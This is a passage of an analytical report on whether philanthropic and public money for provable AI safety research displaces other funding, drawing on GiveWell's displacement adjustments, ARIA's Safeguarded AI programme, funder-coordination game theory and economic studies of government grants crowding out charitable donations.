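The project with a 65% chance of replacement was worth only 3.8 per pound. Suppose its benefits would be spread evenly over five years, after which better technology would make it obsolete, and the government would pay one year later than the donor. Paying now saves a fifth of the project's value, so $d$ is 2. The value per pound rises to about 5.1, and the project narrowly beats the next-best grant. If the government would pay only three months later, the value would be about 4.2, and the project would be worth less than that grant.

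### When a grant draws public money in

A grant may also cause the government to spend more on a project. GiveWell has counted this public money in three different ways over the years. Its "magic pills" example, in which a charity and a government each spend $5,000 to save 1,000 lives instead of the 250 the government would have saved alone, shows the difference:

| How to treat the government's $5,000 | Calculation | Cost per life saved | When GiveWell did this |
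|---|---|---|---|
| Count it in full as a cost | $10,000 ÷ 1,000 lives | $10 | 2011 |
| Count half, because its other use was half as effective | $7,500 ÷ 1,000 lives | $7.50 | 2014–16 |
| Leave it out of the cost and subtract the 250 lives | $5,000 ÷ 750 lives | $6.67 | From late 2017 |

The third way is right for a donor because it compares what the donor gives up with what changes as a result. It makes the most difference when others pay much of the cost. Governments and drug companies paid about 60% of the costs of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, and this method made the charity look twice as cost-effective as counting everyone's costs equally did. AMF looked about 20% less cost-effective, mainly because GiveWell thought it was displacing other funders.

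In general, if each pound from the donor moves $L$ pounds of public money into a project, the value per pound is

$$v + L\,(v-g)$$

This formula is easy to abuse when $L$ is large. ARIA's cancelled £18m machine-learning award required at least £3.6m from other funders. A donor who supplied the £3.6m could have claimed to draw in £5 of public money for every pound. With $v$ at 10 and $g$ at 0.5, each pound would then be worth 57.5. But ARIA could equally have claimed that its award drew in the private money. If ARIA could easily have found another co-funder, the donor would have drawn in no public money and would mainly have saved that co-funder £3.6m.

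GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* shows how absurd leverage claims can become with a hypothetical charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. Every donor could claim leverage of 50 million to one. Contrary to the usual fundraising pitch, GiveWell argues that the higher the claimed ratio, the more likely it is that the other funder would have paid the full cost and is getting the donor to cover part of it. It guesses that a donor has more real influence when the other funder adds much less than the donor gives.

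### What GiveWell does with real numbers

GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) applies these ideas to preventive malaria medicine in Burkina Faso. It measures benefits in units, each worth as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Before adjusting for other funders, a dollar spent on the programme produces 0.105 units. GiveWell thought there was a 50% chance that the Global Fund, an international health funder, or the US President's Malaria Initiative would otherwise pay. If so, it thought the money they saved would produce 0.015 units per dollar elsewhere. The expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.015, or 0.06 units per dollar. This is 43% lower than the unadjusted figure, and reduces the programme's estimated value from about 31 times that of cash transfers to 18 times.

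Drawing in other funding barely affects the value of Malaria Consortium's programme in Burkina Faso. For every $1m that Malaria Consortium spends there, the government contributes about $118,000 in staff time and other resources. GiveWell thinks these resources would otherwise have done little good, so diverting them reduces the programme's value by only 0.3%.

The 50% came from mixed evidence. The programme in Burkina Faso had been fully funded since at least 2019, and the Global Fund had once moved money into it from elsewhere, which suggested that someone would fill a gap. But the Global Fund's money for malaria had stopped growing while the need for it was expected to rise. GiveWell's range for the adjustment, meant to cover the middle half of the possibilities, runs from a 23% cut, which would leave the programme 24 times as good as cash, to a 64% cut, which would leave it 11 times as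 good.

Sokoto and Togo differ more. Sokoto had a 20% chance of another funder and a rating of about 30 times cash, while Togo had a 65% chance and a rating of about 11 times cash. GiveWell valued the displaced money at about 14% of what the same sum would do in the programme, so displacement reduces the programme's value by about 17% in Sokoto and 56% in Togo. If Togo had Sokoto's 20% chance of replacement, its rating would be roughly 21 times cash instead of 11. Displacement therefore accounts for about half of the gap between the two places, and the rest comes from differences in the programme itself, such as its cost or how much malaria there is to prevent.

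GiveWell's values for displaced money vary a lot with whose money it is:

| Whose money | Value compared with cash transfers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic governments (2018 estimate) | About 0.75 times | A rough guess |
| Burkina Faso's government (2023 estimate) | About 1.5 times | Assumes 80% would go to health, 10% to education and 10% to social security |
| Gavi, which funds vaccines | About 2 times | Takes account of Gavi's past success in raising money |
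| Global Fund | About 4.5 times | How it reallocated unused money in 2017–19 |

GiveWell's figure for government spending in Burkina Faso is about 5% of its figure for the malaria programme, the same ratio as 0.5 to 10 in the worked example above. Applying that ratio to British research spending would need a justification. GiveWell compared average public spending with one of the best health programmes it could find, whereas money that ARIA did not spend on one AI project might well go to another.

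### How far to trust the guesses

GiveWell says these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its analysis. It makes them anyway because choosing a number requires its researchers to decide how much displacement matters, not just whether it does. It accepts that the numbers can also look more certain than they are.

Later checks suggest that the uncertainty is real. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that GiveWell had underestimated how many people would get malaria nets without its campaigns. Correcting this lowered its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20–25%. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), one grant was about twice as cost-effective as expected, and a researcher concluded that GiveWell's pre-grant estimates are "pretty noisy". A twofold overestimate could reverse even the favourable case in the worked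 example. If the project were worth 5 per pound instead of 10, a 20% chance of replacement would reduce its value to 4.1, below the next-best grant.

The formulas also leave out long-run effects. If a philanthropist shows that a new idea works and a government then takes it over, the calculation would miss most of the benefit. Partly for this reason, GiveWell gave the No Lean Season programme more money than its estimated cost-effectiveness justified. Long-run effects can also count against a grant. GiveWell has seen national malaria programmes subtract the money they expect from Malaria Consortium when they apply to the Global Fund. It allows for this by raising the likelihood of replacement by 20%, but calls the figure very uncertain.

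Replacement probabilities can also go out of date quickly. After the US aid cuts of 2025, GiveWell said it no longer knew where the gaps would be. It risked missing urgent gaps or filling ones that another funder would have covered, and it had to decide on some grants within a week. Its contacts at other funders and charities were one of its most useful sources of information. ARIA has also been hard to predict because it has changed its plans.

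### Why research is harder than bed nets

If nobody pays for a piece of research now, someone will often do it later, whereas the protection from an unfunded malaria net is lost. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, therefore treats most of the value of extra research money as the value of getting an answer sooner. If a field spends £20m a year, another £1m brings the solution forward by about a twentieth of a year, or 18 days. If public money doubles the field's spending to £40m, the same £1m brings it forward by only nine days.

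With some simplifying assumptions, this leads to a formula for the value of each extra pound:

$$\frac{s\,B}{R\,\ln(y/z)}$$

$B$ is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, $R$ is the field's annual spending, $z$ is everything it has spent so far, and $s$ is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches $y$.

Cotton-Barratt applies this method to nuclear fusion. If the world spends $5bn a year, a solution would be worth $1,000bn a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times the total so far, then each extra dollar produces about $22 of benefit. A donor to provable AI safety can estimate the annual spending, but can do little more than guess at the benefit and the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt thinks the modelling assumptions alone could usually make the answer wrong by a factor of two or three.

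The fusion calculation also leaves out the money freed when the problem is solved, since researchers who would have worked on it for another year can do something else. A donor might value that money at less than its full amount because someone else controls it, and Cotton-Barratt suggests 80% as an example for a malaria vaccine. The freed money usually matters little when the solution is far off and very valuable, but it could matter for a small verification project that several groups are about to finish.

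A more serious problem is that the formula assumes other funders will not react to the donor. Cotton-Barratt expected their giving to change little in the very short term, thought it might rise in the medium term if the work looked promising, and suspected it might fall in the long run once the best opportunities had gone. Measuring the reaction after one year could therefore lead a donor to the opposite conclusion from measuring it after ten.

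Donors may also struggle to tell whether another funder has replaced a research project. Two distributions of nets to the same district are clearly substitutes. But suppose a foundation declines to fund a method for checking specifications, and ARIA later funds a different method that solves half of the same problem. A donor could call that full replacement, partial replacement or none, and the value of $p$ would depend on that choice. In a comment on *Pareto distributed opportunities*, Cotton-Barratt notes that even a newly invented research area may displace work in other areas.

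GiveWell could follow up five failed net distributions to see who stepped in. The nearest equivalent in provable safety is the £18m award that ARIA cancelled, and one case is not enough to estimate how likely another funder is to step in.

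## What would the public money and the philanthropic money have done otherwise?

Public and philanthropic funders give up different things when they fund provable AI safety. Without Safeguarded AI, ARIA would probably have spent most of the £59m on other sciences. A philanthropist who cares about AI safety would have spent the same money on other safety work, such as testing models, studying their internal workings or advising governments.

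Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a proof does 10 units of good per pound and the philanthropist's next-best grant does 5. ARIA's other science might do 0.5 if we count only benefits to AI safety. A pound from each funder then does 15 units of good in total if ARIA pays for the proof and the philanthropist makes the other grant, but only 10.5 if the philanthropist pays for the proof and ARIA funds other science. A donor who cares only about AI safety should therefore want ARIA to pay for the proof, and should worry more about philanthropy displacing public money than the reverse, because a freed public pound does 0.5 units of good while a freed philanthropic pound does 5.

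### Where ARIA's money would have gone

ARIA had 15 programmes by March 2026, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). One aims to create medicines that protect against a wide range of respiratory viruses, and another to help wild species adapt faster. Apart from Safeguarded AI, only Scaling Trust seems to have much to do with guarantees for AI. ARIA has also put £50m into a laboratory that aims to make large AI systems cheaper to run, which some safety donors might consider harmful. But a donor who worries about pandemics as well as AI could value the antiviral work at far more than 0.5. If that value is above 5, the donor should prefer to pay for the proof so that ARIA can fund the antiviral work.

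Those were the alternatives before ARIA committed the £59m. Once the programme existed, money that ARIA saved on one project could stay inside it, as the £18m from the cancelled machine-learning award did. The value of freed public money therefore depends on when a philanthropist steps in, and on which public body would otherwise have paid:

| Money the grant frees | Likely next use | Assumed value per pound | Value of the grant per pound, at a 65% chance of replacement |
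|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's, before it commits to a programme | Another science | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| ARIA's, inside Safeguarded AI | Another provable-safety project | 8 | 8.7 |
| The AI Security Institute's | Other AI safety research | 5 | 6.8 |

The philanthropist's next-best grant is worth 5, so whether the project is a good choice depends on where the public money goes next. The AI Security Institute matters here because it has a large budget (£240m, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*) and would probably spend any savings on AI safety.

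ARIA's money wouldn't always have gone to another ARIA project, either. In 2025–26 ARIA spent £152.3m of an authorised £183.9m. It doesn't try to spend up to its limit, because it wants to be able to stop projects that disappoint. Under the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) with its sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ARIA loses any grant money it has not drawn down by the end of the year. Another £1m spent on proofs that year could therefore have come from the £31.7m left unspent rather than from antivirals, in which case the alternative was general public spending.

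DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £220m in 2026–27 to £400m in 2029–30. ARIA will have new programmes to fund, but if it turns down a good proof project in those years, lack of money is unlikely to be the only reason.

### How the government judges what its money adds

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, also requires officials to consider additionality. It tells them to compare each proposal with "business as usual", meaning what would happen without it, including what other people would do. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are "deadweight", and only the rest counts as additional. Officials must also explain why businesses, households and charities can't achieve the result themselves. If a foundation was about to pay for a proof, an official following this guidance would count the proof as deadweight.

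The guidance defines opportunity cost more narrowly than a philanthropist would. Taxes and borrowing have economic costs, but the UK government generally tells officials to leave these out of appraisals, because it sets departments' budgets before anyone appraises a project. The relevant alternative is therefore something else the same budget could fund. Officials also don't have to justify a whole programme each time they appraise part of it. Someone choosing between proof tools at ARIA takes Safeguarded AI as given, much as someone choosing the signals for a new railway takes the railway as given.

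Under the guidance, officials also normally count only benefits to UK residents, who are under 1% of the world's population. If safer AI helped everyone equally, a British appraisal would leave out more than 99% of the benefit, while many philanthropists would count all of it. Governments may therefore not fund good safety projects that would easily meet a philanthropist's criteria.

ARIA has more freedom than most public bodies. It had to clear only one business case with the Treasury, covering the whole agency, for the budget the government announced in 2020. ARIA, not ministers, chooses its programmes. Nobody in government therefore had to show that Safeguarded AI was a better use of £59m than hospitals or ordinary research grants.

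ARIA applies its own test instead. Ammann lists three conditions for a programme: it should change people's view of what is possible or valuable, it could bring very large social and economic returns, and it "is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". ARIA (2024) has also asked applicants to explain how their approach differs from technologies others are funding or developing. In *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), the policy statement that set out the plan for the agency, the UK government warned ARIA against paying for joint projects with private funders who would have funded similar work alone.

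ARIA's test is useful, but it covers only whether a breakthrough would happen without ARIA, not whether the money would do more good elsewhere. "Unlikely" also gives no probability, and it doesn't distinguish a breakthrough that would never come from one that would come two years later. Ammann doesn't estimate the probability or the delay for Safeguarded AI.

The programme's move to cybersecurity makes the test harder to pass. Google DeepMind and private investors are already funding work to verify ordinary software, while far fewer funders seem likely to pay for a proof about a neural network that runs a power grid. ARIA may still be adding a lot in cybersecurity, for instance through its red team and open-source tools, but others would probably have done more of that work without it.

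### What a philanthropist gives up

The alternatives to a philanthropic grant for proofs are easier to list because funders have paid for them for years. Coefficient Giving has funded a benchmark of AI hacking ability, research on keeping AI under control even if it resists, work on securing AI hardware, and training for new safety researchers. It has also funded formal verification through a start-up called Theorem.

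Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives a rough idea of what such alternatives are worth. Most of the money behind its AI safety grants comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. On 2 October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point other donors to grants that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. It gave four reasons:

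- Good Ventures turns down some excellent grants, such as certain grants to conservative policy groups.
- Many organisations, especially in policy, need money from several sources. Some limit Good Ventures' share of their budget, so another donor's $1 can allow Good Ventures to give about $1 more.
- A field with one dominant funder inherits that funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants.
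- AI safety as a whole has too little money.

The last reason can't explain the multiple, because a shortage of money across the field makes Good Ventures' next grant more valuable as well as everyone else's. The other reasons could explain it, but they apply better to policy groups, whose influence depends partly on who funds them, than to proof tools, since a computer can check a proof regardless of who paid for it. Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the figure, and it advises the donors it was trying to attract. It knows the available grants better than almost anyone, so its estimate deserves some weight but shouldn't be treated as precise.

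If the estimate is right, it weakens the case for outside donors to fund proofs. Suppose Good Ventures' next AI safety grant does 5 units of good per pound. An outside donor who follows Coefficient Giving's advice could then do 10 to 25 units per pound, so funding a proof that does 10 would at best match the donor's other options, even if no government would pay for it. Good Ventures would still do more good by funding the proof than by making its next grant. By this reckoning, ARIA gives up the least to fund a proof and an independent safety donor gives up the most.

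### Does the 2–5 times figure still hold?

Philanthropists can expect to have much more money to give than they could in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, has committed $25bn, though over an unspecified period and partly for other causes, such as life sciences. Anthropic's employees and other shareholders could also give very large sums once they can sell their shares. Anthropic was still preparing for a stock-market listing when it amended its S-1 securities filing in November 2026. Employees often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell.

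Even a small part of the OpenAI Foundation's $25bn could substantially increase philanthropic funding for AI safety. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent $9–15bn on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750m for AI safety. If the foundation spent the money evenly over ten years and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, it would add $250m a year, or between a third and just over half of the 2024 total.

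New donors will probably fund some of the best opportunities that Good Ventures has left unfunded. If returns are logarithmic, a twofold advantage disappears once total spending on those opportunities has doubled, and a fivefold advantage once it has grown fivefold, as long as the value of Good Ventures' own next grant stays the same. Some of the advantage may remain because the new money also has restrictions. An organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models can't easily take money from the OpenAI Foundation and still look independent. A donor with no ties to AI companies could therefore still be unusually valuable to evaluators and watchdogs, even if the field has much more money.

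Proofs have less of this problem because outsiders can check them, although a funder could still influence which specifications researchers try to prove. Provable safety is therefore a relatively good use of money from AI companies' shareholders, and independent donors have more reason to fund something else. The figure of 2–5 was plausible for some grants in late 2025, but Coefficient Giving has not updated it, and it may not describe the average AI safety grant at the end of 2026.

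### Steering public money instead of replacing it

A philanthropist can also try to influence how the government spends its money. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (Abraham Rowe, 2025) explains why this might be worth more than it seems. Suppose one adviser persuades a careful donor to move $1m from a charity that does 95 units of good per dollar to one that does 105. Another persuades a conventional foundation to move $1m from something useless to a charity that does 10 per dollar. Each has added 10 million units of good, even though the second adviser's charity is far less effective, because the foundation's money would otherwise have done none.

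Helping one researcher write a strong proposal to ARIA could redirect a lot of public money. The government's 2021 policy statement gives a hypothetical example in which a prospective programme manager gets £50,000 to develop a proposal, then £20m over five years to carry it out. Each decision needs only two approvals.

Suppose a foundation spends £100,000 on this, and it raises the chance that ARIA funds a £20m programme of proofs by one percentage point. If ARIA would otherwise have spent the money on science worth 0.5 units per pound, the expected gain is

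$$0.01 \times £20\text{m} \times (10 - 0.5) = 1.9 \text{ million units.}$$

Spending the £100,000 on the foundation's next-best grant would have produced 0.5 million units, so steering ARIA is nearly four times as good. It remains better unless the foundation values ARIA's other science at more than 7.5 units per pound. If the same effort instead redirected £20m that the AI Security Institute would have spent on safety research worth 8 units per pound, the expected gain would fall to 0.4 million units and the next-best grant would be better.

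Rowe's argument passes this test, but the result depends heavily on the one percentage point, which is a guess. Caroline Mills, a fundraiser with a decade of experience, replied to Rowe that funders who show no interest in a cause are very hard to move and can take years to persuade. ARIA's independence makes this harder, because lobbying ministers won't change its choice of programmes. But ARIA has already shown an interest in provable safety, so it should be easier to persuade it to fund a second programme than the first.

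Another objection, which Rowe considers fairly strong, is that talented people also have other work they could do. A verification expert who spends a year writing a proposal for ARIA does no proofs that year. The £100,000 doesn't include the value of that lost work, unless the foundation would have paid the same person to do similar work. The best grants in AI safety might also differ greatly in value, in which case improving an already careful donor's choices could be worth more than redirecting ARIA's.

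### When each funder waits for the other

A foundation that wants ARIA to pay has a reason to hide its own interest, because if ARIA learns that the foundation would cover the whole cost, the project no longer looks "unlikely" to happen without ARIA. The foundation also has a reason to hold back if it thinks ARIA might pay. If both funders apply their tests of additionality carefully, each can end up waiting for the other.

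Suppose a project is worth 10 to both funders, and each has another use for its money that it values at 5. (ARIA values its other science more highly than a safety donor would.) If both pay for the project separately, they duplicate the work and gain nothing extra. The first number in each cell is the foundation's payoff and the second is ARIA's:

| | ARIA pays | ARIA waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Foundation pays** | 10, 10 | 10, 15 |
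| **Foundation waits** | 15, 10 | 5, 5 |

Each funder does best if the other pays, but paying alone is better than leaving the project unfunded. When the funders can't communicate, the usual solution in game theory is for each to pay with probability $1 - a/v$, where $v$ is the value of the project and $a$ is the value of the other use of the money. Here that probability is 50%, so neither funder pays a quarter of the time, and both pay a quarter of the time. If the other use were worth 8, the project would go unfunded 64% of the time.

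Adding potential funders can raise the chance that nobody pays, which is $(a/v)^{n/(n-1)}$ with $n$ funders. In the original example, it rises from 25% with two funders to 46% with ten. The new AI fortunes could therefore increase the total money available while making each donor more inclined to leave a particular project to someone else. Real funders don't choose at random, and they can usually change their minds later, so a delay is more likely than no funding at all.

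GiveWell ran into this problem in its early work with Good Ventures. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Each would rather give nothing if the other will pay, so neither wants to be honest about their plans. GiveWell's ideal solution is for them to tell each other the truth and pay half each. In the example above, this would give each funder 12.5, which is the 10 from the project plus half the value of the other use. Without communication, each can expect only 10.

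A case that year shows how a donor can lose influence by being honest about their plans. A donor told GiveWell about a plan to give $1m to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, the deworming charity. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3m, while the donor preferred up to $8.3m. If GiveWell had fully accounted for this gift, it would have recommended that others give $1m less, and the charity would have raised $6.3m. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, it would have raised $7.3m. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8m, to give donors less reason to hide their plans in future. It also had Good Ventures announce its grants before most individuals gave, so that neither side could wait the other out.

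GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) recommended that Good Ventures fund a fixed share of the gaps and leave the rest to individual donors. Good Ventures would cover all of the most urgent gaps, worth $24.9m, and aim to cover about half of the total for good opportunities that suited individual donors. The recommendation came to about $44.4m. If Good Ventures had instead waited and filled whatever gaps remained, an individual's gift would only have saved Good Ventures money. If it had matched each gift, other people would have decided how much it gave and to whom, a drawback that Open Philanthropy (2016) also recorded after a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali.

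Good Ventures dropped this approach in 2016 and began setting its budget for GiveWell's charities according to its wider priorities. Ben Hoffman criticized fixed shares in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He thought it needlessly adversarial to plan for other donors to withdraw when they hadn't done so, and argued that a funder as large as Good Ventures should probably pay more than half. Fixed shares have another weakness when a gap carries over from one year to the next, because a donor who fills more of it now leaves less for the large funder to fill later.

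An equal split would also be wrong for ARIA and a safety donor, at least from the donor's point of view. If ARIA's other science is worth 0.5 to AI safety, the total value to AI safety is 15 when ARIA pays for everything and about 12.8 when each pays half. Michelle Hutchinson suggested in a comment on GiveWell's post that one donor should fill the original gap while the other funds the best alternative they can find together. That fits this case well if the funders share enough goals, but ARIA has little reason to give up its antivirals so that a foundation can fund AI evaluations.

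A smaller fixed share might be more realistic. The cancelled machine-learning award would have required other funders to supply at least a sixth of the combined money. At a sixth, the total value to AI safety in the example is about 14.3. If the foundation publicly commits to that share and no more, ARIA can see that the project depends on public money. This works only if people believe the limit. GiveWell made an exception for its most urgent gaps, and a foundation that cares about AI safety would be tempted to do the same. ARIA could then wait for the foundation to exceed its limit on the projects where delay does the most harm.

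The maintenance of ARIA's open-source proof tools after 2027 is still an open question and could become such a case, because either a public body or a foundation could pay for it. A foundation can wait longer than ARIA, because it can usually keep unspent grant money for later years and ARIA can't. But the developers will find other work if nobody has promised to pay them by the time their contracts end.

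## When governments fund a charity, do private donors give less?

Most of the evidence on how donors react to public money comes from ordinary charities such as food banks, shelters and youth clubs. Few individual donors seem to withdraw a pound for every pound the government gives, although in theory those who care only about results should. But a charity with a government grant often raises much less private money anyway, because it puts less effort into fundraising.

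### Why a grant might change nothing

Suppose a donor with £1,000 wants a charity to have £100. If nobody else gives, the donor gives the whole £100 and keeps £900. If the government instead taxes the donor £30 and passes the money to the charity, the donor gives only the remaining £70. The charity still ends up with £100 and the donor with £900, just as they would have without the grant.

This happens because the tax and the grant cancel out. If the donor has income $y$, pays tax $t$ and wants the charity to have $G$ in total, the donor gives $G - t$ and keeps

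$$y - t - (G - t) = y - G.$$

The tax cancels out, so the donor has the same choice as before and no reason to choose differently. Economists call this the neutrality result, and Warr published an early version in the 1980s. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it to any group of people who give to the same cause. Moving a little wealth between them doesn't change how much the cause receives, but moving a lot can, because some people start or stop giving. In the example, a £120 tax would reduce the donor's gift to zero and leave the charity with £20 more than the donor wanted it to have.

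Crowding out is also incomplete when people who don't give to the charity pay some of the tax, as Payne (1998) notes in *Does the government crowd-out private donations?*. Suppose the donor always wants the charity to have a tenth of what the two of them have between them:

| Who pays for the £30 grant | Donor's gift | Charity's total | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor | £70 | £100 | 100% |
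| The donor pays £10, others pay £20 | £72 | £102 | 93% |
| Others pay all of it | £73 | £103 | 90% |

Even when other people pay for the whole grant, the donor takes back £27 of the £30 and spends it on something else.

### Warm glow, signals and seed money

People may also give because they enjoy giving, which the economist James Andreoni called a "warm glow". A donor who feels it might respond to the £30 grant by cutting their gift to £85 instead of £70, making crowding out 50%. IZA's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a recently updated research review, describes an experiment that tested for this. Participants received $10 and could give some of it to a charity they chose. The experimenters reduced their own gift to the charity by the same amount, so the charity's total never changed. Someone who cared only about that total would have kept the $10, but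 participants gave away about a fifth of it on average.

A grant can also attract donors by signalling that a charity is good. Officials may have examined its accounts and plans, which most donors have no time to do. If this is how grants attract donors, the effect should be strongest for charities that people know little about. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, cites a study by Heutel that found this pattern, with a more positive link between grants and donations among younger charities.

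Grants can also act as seed money for projects with large fixed costs. If a charity needs a new building that no single donor can afford, each donor may give nothing because they expect the others to give nothing. A large early grant can break this deadlock. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, an overview by Andreoni, describes how fundraisers often deal with the same problem by raising about 30% of the target from a few large donors before they announce a campaign.

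Donors can react to a grant only if they know about it, and often they don't. De Wit, Bekkers and Broese van Groenou (2017), in *Heterogeneity in crowding-out*, compared Dutch survey data on donations with charities' finances and press coverage from 2002 to 2014. Press coverage often did not reflect real changes in government support. They found crowding out in social services, health and nature, but not in international development. Even where it occurred, donors did not fully make up for government cuts.

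### When one event moves everybody

Simply comparing grants with donations can give the wrong answer. After an earthquake, both the government and the public give more to the Red Cross, so grants and donations rise together even if the grants attracted none of the donations. Popular charities create the same problem, because the people who donate to them also elect the governments that fund them.

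Payne studied data on 430 American non-profits from 1982 to 1992. A simple regression found that government grants had practically no effect on donations. Payne then used an instrument, meaning something that affects a charity's donations only through its grants. The instrument was the amount the government paid directly to individuals in the charity's state. With this correction, each extra dollar of grants reduced donations by about 50 cents, which was statistically different from both zero and a full dollar.

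Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, applied a similar method to data on 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. Their instruments were based on how long each state's members of Congress had served, since senior politicians may be better at securing federal money for their states. Donations rose by 2.5 cents for each dollar of grants in the simple regression, but fell by 76 cents in the one corrected with these instruments.

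The 76-cent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.34. It also depends on which charities are in the sample, falling to 55 cents without charities that deal with crime and the law and rising to $1.26 if environmental charities are added. The instruments are a little odd too, because charities in states with more senior representatives received smaller grants rather than larger ones. The study is good evidence that grants reduced donations to these charities, but weak evidence that the true figure is near 75%.

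### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and Payne also traced the fall in donations to reduced fundraising. They estimated that a $1,000 grant led a charity to spend $141 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising had brought in about $5.60, so this cut cost the charity roughly $800 in gifts. Donations fell by only $757, which implies that donors would have given about $40 more than before the grant if the charity had kept up its fundraising. Including the $141 it saved, the charity ended up about $385 better off from a $1,000 grant.

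Reduced fundraising accounts for at least 70% of the lost donations in every sample. In earlier research on arts and social service organisations, Andreoni and Payne predicted that charities would cut their fundraising when they received grants, and found that they did, by about half in the arts and a third in social services.

Many charities set a target for the year and stop fundraising when they reach it, even though fundraising brings in more than $5 for every dollar spent. They do this because their managers can't keep the surplus, many managers dislike fundraising, and watchdogs give poor ratings to charities that spend heavily on it. A grant helps a charity reach its target sooner, so it stops fundraising earlier.

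Being asked also has a large effect on donors. In an experiment that Andreoni describes in the NBER overview, Salvation Army bell-ringers stood at supermarket entrances. When they covered both doors, donations nearly doubled if they asked shoppers aloud to give instead of only ringing the bell. When they covered only one door and asked aloud, 30% more people used the other door.

If the charity causes the crowding out, the government can act to reduce it. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of each grant with new private donations. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award had a similar co-funding rule.

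### Foundations react differently from the public

In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) used up to 15 years of Canadian tax records for more than 13,000 social welfare and community charities. The records separate gifts from individuals, income from events such as gala dinners, and money from foundations and other charities. For each extra dollar of government grants, the charities lost between 83 and 98 cents of private money. Most of this loss again came from reduced fundraising.

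Individuals would have given more in response to a government grant if the charity had kept up its fundraising. Income from events fell, mostly because charities put less effort into raising it. Foundations and other charities also gave less, which accounted for about a third of all the crowding out, or around 30 cents for each dollar of grants.

Andreoni and Payne suggest that individuals know little about a charity and treat a grant as a sign of quality, whereas foundations already know its quality and conclude that it needs their money less. This is plausible, but they didn't measure what anyone knew. They also had to assume that charities divided their fundraising efficiently between the three sources, because the records give only total fundraising. The result for individuals is less secure than the result for foundations. An earlier version of the study, *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions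 in Canada*, covered about 6,000 charities and found that individual giving hardly changed, but it too found that foundations and other charities gave less.

### Winners and near-winners of lottery grants

The UK's National Lottery offers a more convincing comparison, because many charities applied for the same grants and some only just missed out. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications, most of them decided between 2002 and 2005. About 61% succeeded, and the median award was £139,000. Assessors scored each project, but the committees that chose the winners could overrule them, so some charities lost to others with similar or lower scores. Before the decisions, winners' and losers' incomes had been growing at about the same rate.

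The table shows how much a charity's total income rose over five years for each £1 of lottery money. A figure of £1 means that other income did not change.

| Charities compared | Small (income £10,000–£100,000) | Medium (£100,000–£1m) |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £1.01 | £1.64 |
| Close decisions at the same meeting | £0.97 | £1.11 |
| Close decisions across different meetings | £1.03 | £1.50 |

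The table supports a weaker claim than Andreoni's later overview, which describes these results as crowding in, with the strongest evidence among charities with incomes under £1m. Small charities kept the whole grant but attracted no extra income. Medium-sized charities may have attracted more, but the £1.64 estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and neither comparison of close decisions shows a significant gain. For larger charities, the grants were too small relative to their income for the study to detect much.

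The results for small charities rule out anything like the 75% crowding out in the American study, which would have left them about 25p better off for each pound granted. Winning a grant also seems to have helped charities survive. After adjusting for differences between applicants, winners were about 27% less likely at any given time to stop reporting their income, which is often a sign that a charity has closed.

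The type of grant may explain the difference. The lottery usually paid for a new project, such as a volunteer bureau, that the charity might not otherwise have tried to fund. A grant towards running costs makes it easier for a charity to stop fundraising, because it was already raising money for them. Lottery money also comes from people who choose to buy tickets, so donors have less reason to feel that they have already given through their taxes.

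### Why experiments find more crowding out

De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined the results of earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed donations falling as government support rose (crowding out), and one-third showed them rising (crowding in). In experiments, an extra $1 of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, but in other studies, donations rose by an average of 6 cents.

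Laboratory conditions encourage crowding out. There are usually few other donors, and participants know exactly what the "government" has taken from them and where it went. The IZA review describes experiments in which crowding out was small when participants didn't know where the charity's other money came from, but complete when the experimenters told them that it came from a tax on their own money.

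The average of 6 cents isn't a reliable guide to real donors either. It includes studies that didn't correct for events that move donors and governments together. That correction moved Payne's estimate from about zero to 50 cents, so the true average is probably more negative. But the similarity between the 64 cents from experiments and Andreoni and Payne's 76 cents is partly a coincidence. The experiments measure how donors react when nobody is fundraising, whereas most of the 76 cents came from charities cutting their fundraising.

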